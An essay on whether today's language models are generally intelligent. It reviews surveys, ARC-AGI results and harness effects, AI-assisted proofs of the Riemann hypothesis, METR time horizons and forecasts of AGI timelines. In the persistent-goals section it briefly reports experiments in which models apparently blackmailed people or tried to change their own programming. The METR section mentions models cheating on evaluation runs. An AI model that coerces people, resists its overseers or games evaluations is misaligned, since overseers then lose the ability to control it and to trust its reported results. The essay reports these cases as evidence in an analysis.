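AAAI also surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report. Of these, 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. The best-known result is that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented this as a finding about large language models, but the question covered all current approaches.

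Respondents could skip topics. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the results for each topic may mainly reflect the views of the people most interested in it. The 76% figure also does not measure when respondents expected AGI to arrive. Someone who expected a new method to produce AGI within two years could have given the same answer as someone who thought AGI was a century away.

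Another of the survey's results already looks dated. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system with human-level reasoning. Language models have since solved major mathematical problems mostly by reasoning in text, although they use symbolic tools such as proof checkers.

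Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, describes a newer survey, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, in April and May 2026 when AGI would arrive. Their median answer was 2050, so at least half of them did not think AGI had already been built. But the survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human. No individual person could meet that standard, so a panellist could answer 2050 and still agree with Chen and colleagues that today's models match the general intelligence of a single human.

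### Learning after deployment

Developers normally fix a model's weights before they release it, so the model doesn't learn from its work the way an employee does. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) grants that models have substantial "functional understanding" in limited domains but says they lack persistent learning and a stable internal state. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that the AAAI panel similarly said models could not learn continuously and had no structured memory of past events.

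A model can still learn during a task by using what is in its input, and a harness can save its notes for later. This can make a large difference to its performance. AGI Society reports that, with the same weights, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, when it used a standard harness and 99.9% when it used one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

The claim that models can't learn anything in use is therefore out of date, though their experience still doesn't ordinarily change their weights. A person with Henry Molaison's memory loss could keep a diary, but would have to reread it every day, and much of what people learn in a job is hard to write down. A model's saved notes are probably limited in the same way.

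### Learning from few examples

*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues that scaling is unlikely to produce AGI because people can learn from a few examples, while language models need vast amounts of data to match people at individual tasks. The *Nature* article answers that someone who takes ten years to become a chess master plays as well as someone who takes one year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that the gap between people and models is far larger than in the chess example. A child learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the words a model needs, which Freschi took as a sign that the child recognises patterns while the model relies on volume. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than a person.

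The chess example is a good answer if intelligence means skill. It is no help under Chollet's definition, which is about efficiency.

Training a model from scratch still takes far more text than any child encounters, but a trained model can learn some new tasks very quickly. Critics often treat these two kinds of learning as one. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, whose puzzles come with no instructions. The claim that a model needs vast data is no longer true for tasks like these. A human adult also brings years of experience to the puzzles, so it is reasonable to compare the adult with the trained model. Comparing a model with a newborn child addresses how each acquired its abilities.

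### Persistent goals

Quattrociocchi and colleagues wrote that language models lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to assign and correct their work. The criticism about long tasks is out of date, at least in engineering, where Claude Fable 5.2 can work on a problem for days. To do so, it has to keep pursuing one goal, divide it into smaller ones and change the plan when something fails.

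The Nature article conceded that models don't start anything unprompted, and this is still mostly true, because an agent's work ordinarily begins with a request. Conner thought a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations. Current agents can do part of this. ARC-AGI-3 has no stated goal, so agents have to work out the goal by exploring. But they don't normally choose their own projects. Many people also spend their working day on goals that an employer has set, and nobody considers them less intelligent for it, but they could decide to do something else.

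Another commenter on Daily Nous mentioned experiments in which models had apparently blackmailed people or tried to change their own programming. These experiments suggest that a model can keep a goal against a user's wishes. They are weaker evidence that it can develop one by itself, because the researchers usually designed the situation to create the conflict.

### Reliability

Language models sometimes state falsehoods confidently. Chen and colleagues replied that people also have false memories and biases, which they often assert confidently. Their reply shows that a generally intelligent system can make mistakes, but models' mistakes follow a different pattern from people's. A commenter on Daily Nous said a philosophy professor could tell you roughly where their knowledge ends, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* adds that a person who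 has one skill usually has similar ones, but a model may answer a question perfectly and then fail when someone rewords it. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes a gap between models' statements and their actions as agents.

Yann LeCun has argued that unreliability is built into language models. The forum user vessenes, in *Any insider takes on Yann LeCun's push against current architectures?*, explains his reasoning that a model generates one token at a time, so its errors accumulate and it can never stop making things up. According to vessenes, LeCun would prefer a system that evaluates a whole response at once, using a quantity he calls energy, and is trained to make that energy low.

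In the simplest version of the argument, each token has a fixed probability *e* of ruining the answer, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens less than 0.01%. The arithmetic is right, but the assumption that errors are permanent is wrong. Reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes, and developers reward them for getting the final answer right. An agent that works for days produces far more than 10,000 tokens, so it would almost never succeed if LeCun's assumption held.

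Errors accumulate when a model has to write out a long solution without correcting it, which makes the results of *The Illusion of Thinking* harder to interpret. This June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on puzzles that could be made gradually harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for 7 discs and 1,023 for 10.

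On the easiest puzzles, models that reasoned at length did no better than models that answered directly. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to reason less, even though they had room to write more. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help much. The Apple researchers concluded that the models had fundamental limits in reasoning.

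A sudden collapse doesn't by itself show that a model can't reason. A solver that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has an 88% chance of completing the puzzle with 7 discs, a 36% chance with 10 and almost no chance with 15. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, that the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could solve the puzzle with 15 discs. He also noticed that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have solved them.

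*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated two of the experiments and found that each side was partly right. Models solved river-crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs of travellers once the researchers used only puzzles that had solutions. But the models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about 8 discs, even when they could give their answer a few moves at a time, so output limits did not fully explain their failures.

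Later in 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues got language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used a harness, software that prompted the model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several copies of the model. The prompt supplied the strategy, so this tested reliable execution, not the ability to find a plan. Whether the result counts in the model's favour depends on whether the harness belongs to the system being judged.

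Apple tested models that are now well out of date, but reliability is still a problem on practical work. AGI Society lists Astra's scores as 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These benchmarks contain difficult tasks, so a score below 100% doesn't show that a model is less reliable than a person. Comparing the two would require giving people the same tasks under the same conditions.

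## What tests on unfamiliar problems have shown

Whether a model is generally intelligent depends partly on how it handles problems unlike those in its training. Its scores on office work or programming aren't enough to show this, because it may have trained on thousands of similar tasks. Better evidence comes from puzzles and games that their designers keep secret, and from open problems in mathematics, whose solutions could not have been in the training data because no one had found them yet.

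### Puzzles with a hidden rule

François Chollet published the first version of ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

In one of the public puzzles, the input is a 3 × 3 grid with some cells in one colour and the rest black. The output is a 9 × 9 grid made up of nine 3 × 3 blocks, one for each cell of the input. A block is a copy of the whole input if its cell is coloured and all black if its cell is black, so an L shape becomes a large L made of small Ls.

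Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help, and official scores come from puzzles that developers never see. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs the tests, and its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the early results. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best competition score reached 53.5%, helped by "test-time training", in which a system adjusts its weights while it is being tested. Language models that answer without first reasoning at length did badly, and were still doing badly in March 2026.

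The foundation released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but the rules have more steps, and people take about five minutes per puzzle instead of 30 seconds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best of 1,455 teams scored 24% that year. The 2026 results came out on 4 December. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

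*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another of that year's entries, which scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Several agents independently write, test and correct programs that turn inputs into outputs. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. This works well because the examples in each puzzle expose most wrong rules before the system has to answer.

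A high score on secret puzzles is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the reasoning that worked. Each secret puzzle is then new but resembles many the model has practised. The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the test's number code for colours, such as 3 for green, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. This shows the model had trained on ARC data, but not how much the data helped. Faisal also reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small can't have much general knowledge, so solving about a third of these puzzles doesn't require much.

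### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and has up to seven actions, but nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. In one game, LS20, the player must carry a symbol to a goal and make it match a target on the way, for example by touching a marker that rotates it. Moving uses energy. Refuelling stations restore it, but each works only once.

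Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games is therefore true of people as a group, but a typical person would probably fail some of them.

The score for a level is (*h* ÷ *a*)², where *a* is the number of actions the system took and *h* is roughly the median number among the people who finished the level. A system that takes twice *h* actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times *h* gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a system that matches *h* on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. Only actions in the game count, so a system can reason and run programs between them for as long as it likes without losing points.

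The table shows how quickly scores rose. The two right-hand columns are for different harnesses, the software around the model.

| System | Score reported | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
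| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

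### What the adapter changes

OpenAI explained the effect of the harness in July, after Sol's low score had puzzled its researchers. The standard harness deletes the model's private reasoning after every action, according to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The model can still see its past actions and some short notes, but not the plans behind those actions, so it has to work out the game again each turn. The harness also drops the oldest messages once the record exceeds 175,000 characters.

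OpenAI's version of the harness changed both: it kept the private reasoning from one action to the next, and it compressed long records instead of cutting off the beginning. On the public games, which are easier than the private ones, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had passed the first level with the standard harness. With the new settings, Sol completed all six levels. The adapter that Astra used in September makes the same two changes.

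One reading is that the model had the ability all along. The weights are the same in both tests, and neither setting gives the model any information about the games. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, and nobody would say that getting their memory back had made them intelligent. ARC Prize (2026) reports that Tufa Labs, which won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition, found in an earlier entry that handmade tools hurt its model. The team attributed its gains to better models and to showing them the board as an image.

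The other interpretation is that the harness supplies part of the ability. Constantin notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% in the standard harness at maximum effort. On this test, keeping the record of the game mattered more than more reasoning about each move.

Some harnesses clearly solve part of the problem themselves. The foundation released one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human solutions. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that has the model write its theory of the game as a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness checks the program against everything that has happened so far and reports any errors. An ordinary search algorithm then uses the program to look for a winning sequence of actions. As the model carries out the plan, the harness stops it at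 the first wrong prediction.

With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games, compared with 58.7% in its usual programming harness. Zeng and colleagues also removed parts of Schema and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten hardest games. The score fell from 72.9% to 59.2% without the search tools and to 52.4% without the checks during play. They concluded that leading models can understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use that ability. But a person playing these games has to find the plan and notice surprises unaided, so the software accounts for part of Schema's score.

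OpenAI's adapter does much less than Schema. It gives the model a memory of its own work but doesn't search for plans or check predictions. The first reading, that the model can work out these games, therefore fits Astra better. The lower score is still informative because the standard harness lets a model keep any notes it writes. A model that always knew what it would need later would lose little by relying on those notes. Astra lost a lot, and Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can do better with notes alone. The standard harness therefore tests how well a model chooses what to write down, which matters in any job too long for it to keep a full record.

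OpenAI may also have trained Astra on games of this kind. The private games use different mechanisms from the public ones, but developers had five months to train models on imitations. Results on a newer test make it less likely that such training explains the whole score. DiG-bench, released in August 2026, has text games in which players see only short strings of letters, numbers and symbols and must discover the rules and how to win. Astra came out in early September, so OpenAI had little time to train it on these games. Zeng and colleagues found that, with a basic harness, Astra solved 19 of the 21 public games at its highest reasoning effort but only 11 at medium effort. With Schema, it solved all 21 at the highest effort.

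Other results show the limits of this ability. On DiG-bench, the best model tested won 71.4% of all the games but only 40% of those in the two hardest tiers, whereas at least one person solved each game on the first attempt. Handmade strategies can also fail to carry over from one game to another. The ARC Prize Foundation tested a harness that Duke University researchers had built after seeing three of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another game.

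### The Riemann hypothesis

GPT-5.6 Sol had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades, when it scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Members of the public finish the games in that test in minutes, so how hard a problem is for people is a poor guide to how unfamiliar it will be to a model.

The best-known mathematical result of the autumn is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. This limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

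On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released the proof, which he had worked on with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) summarises his note about how they found it. They started from Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. It uses polynomials that are zero many times over at the same point, as *x*³ is zero three times over at *x* = 0. The whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating them with a chain of "theta lifts", a known way of carrying functions from one group of symmetries to another.

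People contributed Stepanov's method, a long list of other published theorems and the formal statement of the problem. Alpöge's note is the main evidence for who had which idea, and he works for the company that makes Claude. But he wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, which makes it unlikely that he supplied most of it himself.

Nobody could have checked this proof by reading it. A version in ordinary prose ran past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge chose not to publish it. What he released was about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. A statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), sets out what they had to confirm:

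1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted this statement, which was in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics, before the proof existed.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
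4. Every step is valid. Lean's own checker and several independent ones accepted the proof. Two of these come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

The third check matters because a program could redefine a term and then prove something easier under the same name. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter version on 25 November, with about 76,000 lines in its compact edition. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran this version through six checkers, and all accepted it.

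Mathematicians know that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true but can't yet fully explain why. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. Its draft of 22 November reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements in classical language and relies on the Lean code for the rest.

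### The Navier–Stokes equations

The second result is OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A long-standing question is whether a flow that starts smooth can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed at some point. The proof covers the forced equations, in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

An internal model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra only formalised and checked it. Formalising a finished proof requires great care and a good knowledge of formal mathematics, but the ideas are already in the proof. The result is therefore evidence that the internal model can solve a new problem, and much weaker evidence that Astra can.

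### Which claims about novelty survive

These results refute the claim that models can only repeat or lightly rearrange what they have read. The Riemann proof combines known theorems and extends a known method, but so does most mathematics by people. Number theorists had access to the same theorems and did not find the proof, so even if this counts as recombination, it can solve problems that nobody had solved before.

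In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation made the narrower claim that models reason well only where they have plenty of relevant knowledge and an exact way of checking answers. It contrasted them with people, whose reasoning it said is "*not* bound by domain knowledge". The contrast is too strong, because people's reasoning can also depend on what a problem is about. In a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most get it wrong when the rule is about letters and numbers, but most get it right when it is about who is old enough to drink beer.

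Part of the claim about models is still plausible. Astra's results in the games count against the part about knowledge, because the games avoid language and culture and the model had to discover each one's rules. The part about checking may still be right, because a model can use Lean to check whether a proof is valid and can see when it has finished a level of a game, but it has no comparable signal for a business strategy or a legal judgment. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called Astra impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world, a prediction that neither the games nor the proofs test.

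People also still learn these games far more cheaply. Astra's best run in September cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each. The foundation paid its human players $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. Astra needed fewer moves than most people, but its score doesn't count the computation behind each move. The cost matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to use a model for unfamiliar work, though it may not matter by Chollet's definition, which measures experience rather than cost.

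The hardest claim to test is that models can apply ideas but can't invent them. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to measure what it calls the "invention gap". Claude's use of theta lifts in place of Stepanov's repeated zeros may already be a counterexample. Number theorists will be better able to judge whether this substitution was a new idea or a routine analogy once one of them can explain the whole proof.

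## The case for general AI within a few years

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply during 2026, but forecasters can't use that trend to predict when general AI will arrive, because the maximum score is 100% and a system could reach it without being able to do most jobs. Those who expect general AI within a few years mostly extrapolate quantities that have no upper limit, such as the computing power used in training, the length of the tasks that models complete, and the pace of AI research.

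### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made the best-known early forecast of this kind in 2020, for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated how much computation training such a system would take with 2020 methods, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, and how much computation developers could afford each year. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was then roughly the probability that a developer could afford to train it by then.

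The first estimate was the hardest, and Cotra based it on several "anchors" from biology. The lowest was the computation a brain does in the first 30 years of life, about 10²⁴ operations if it performs about 10¹⁵ per second. The highest was the computation done by every nervous system in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra gave most weight to anchors in between, based on training a neural network about as powerful as a brain. These depended on how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. A network that predicts words gets feedback immediately, but one that had to run a project for a month to get one piece of feedback would need millions of times as much computation for each training example.

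Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was near 2050. In 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040, partly because an AI that could automate AI research might be enough to bring about the rest of the transformation, and such an AI might learn to do that research from short tasks with quick feedback.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that engineers use computation so differently from brains and evolution that biology is a poor guide to what a machine needs. The range of Cotra's anchors supports his objection. The lowest and highest differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast date depended heavily on how much weight Cotra gave to each. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times the lowest anchor, which is the computation a human brain performs by age 30. Language models haven't yet transformed the world on the scale Cotra forecast, but this doesn't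 refute the forecast, because Cotra had given the lowest anchor little weight.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures what models can do rather than what it takes to train them. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them.

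METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task, and reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes, it fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve amounts to this formula:

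odds of success = (*h* ÷ *t*)^*k*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *k* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1. The model then has even odds of completing a 12-hour task. Its odds on a 3-hour task are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance, so its 80% horizon is 3 hours. It has a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour task.

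A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model works alone, and models usually finish several times faster. A model also doesn't have an even chance on every 12-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest. The people METR timed were also new to each project, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

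*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure in 2025, found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had reached about 110 minutes. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In March, Cotra (2026) abandoned that forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed more than 100 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, gives results from a harder set of tests. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks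 that take a person about a working week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A horizon of a working week is well above Cotra's first forecast but, so far, below the second.

### From 12 hours to a working year

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Going from a horizon of 12 hours to one of 2,000 takes about 7.4 doublings. Counting from February 2026, the horizon would reach a working year in mid-2028 if it doubled every four months, and in mid-2030 if it doubled every seven.

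The 12-hour starting point is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 of the software tasks took people more than an estimated 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once. A test can't measure the limit of a model that solves most of its hardest tasks. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks were unreliable. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of the interval.

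| Horizon in February 2026 | Doublings needed | 2,000 hours if doubling takes 4 months | 2,000 hours if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 hours | 8.6 | Late 2028 | Early 2031 |
| 12 hours | 7.4 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| 66 hours | 4.9 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |

The November results give a similar estimate. If Astra's horizon was 40 hours at its release in September 2026, reaching 2,000 hours would take 5.6 doublings, which at 3.6 months each would be complete in May 2028.

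Errors in timing the human experts wouldn't change these dates much. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts and tasks that nobody finished. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow, but that would shift the dates by only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate.

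A larger doubt is whether the trend will continue into much longer tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has enough data to say how hard the next fiftyfold increase will be.

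AI agents that could reliably do only 80-hour tasks might be able to complete a year-long software project if AI managers could divide it well enough. Cotra points out that such a project consists largely of shorter pieces, whereas a one-hour bug is almost impossible to divide among several people. Cotra doubts that this approach would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. It might still work surprisingly well for many software projects, though Cotra is unsure how far it would go.

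### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most jobs. METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's own figure, which would be about 12 minutes.

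The 80% figure probably makes the gap look too large. If one request in five fails for reasons unrelated to its length, such as a missing file or an impossible instruction, agents will fall short of 80% success even on the shortest tasks. The gap is smaller at 50%. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That suggests a 50% horizon of roughly three hours on real research, compared with about 40 hours in METR's tests. A thirteenfold gap is 3.7 doublings, so real work would lag behind the tests by about 15 months if both improved equally fast.

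Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short period, and a company may give its agents harder work as they improve. But if the difference persists, the dates in the table will be much too early for most jobs.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group whose 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described AI taking over AI research during 2027. Its forecasts now come from a simulation, the AI Futures Model, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The group uses three main milestones:

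- An Automated Coder (AC) is an AI so good that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is roughly an AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI, and it is a higher standard than roughly human ability.

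The first version of the simulation relied on METR's time horizons. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave earlier dates because new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a matter of judgment, and at four months per doubling it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

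By August the group had come to see this as a serious weakness, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift". Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, so an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. In the simplest version, the part above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

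uplift after *m* months = 1 + (*u* − 1) × 2^(*m*/*d*)

Here *u* is today's uplift and *d* is the number of months it takes the part of the uplift above 1 to double. Kokotajlo estimated that *u* was 2, that *d* was 5 and that an Automated Coder would provide an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

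Today's uplift is hard to measure. A METR experiment found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR considered this an underestimate because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated a fourfold speedup in an April survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 1.2 gives a forecast of May 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

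All three methods gave similar dates, but the authors still disagreed. The table shows their median dates for an Automated Coder, with the 10th to 90th percentile range in brackets where they published one.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 (January 2027 – April 2030) | January 2030 (June 2027 – October 2070) | January 2029 (January 2027 – January 2050) |

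### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these methods infer the pace of AI research from outside. From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating it inside Anthropic. They reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

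METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. The table gives METR's estimates as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

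| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make 1.9 an overestimate of the acceleration. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case the comparison with them is misleading. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3.

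The cause of the acceleration is less certain than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. But people can also speed up progress by inventing better methods. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of AI progress had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. METR agreed that causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

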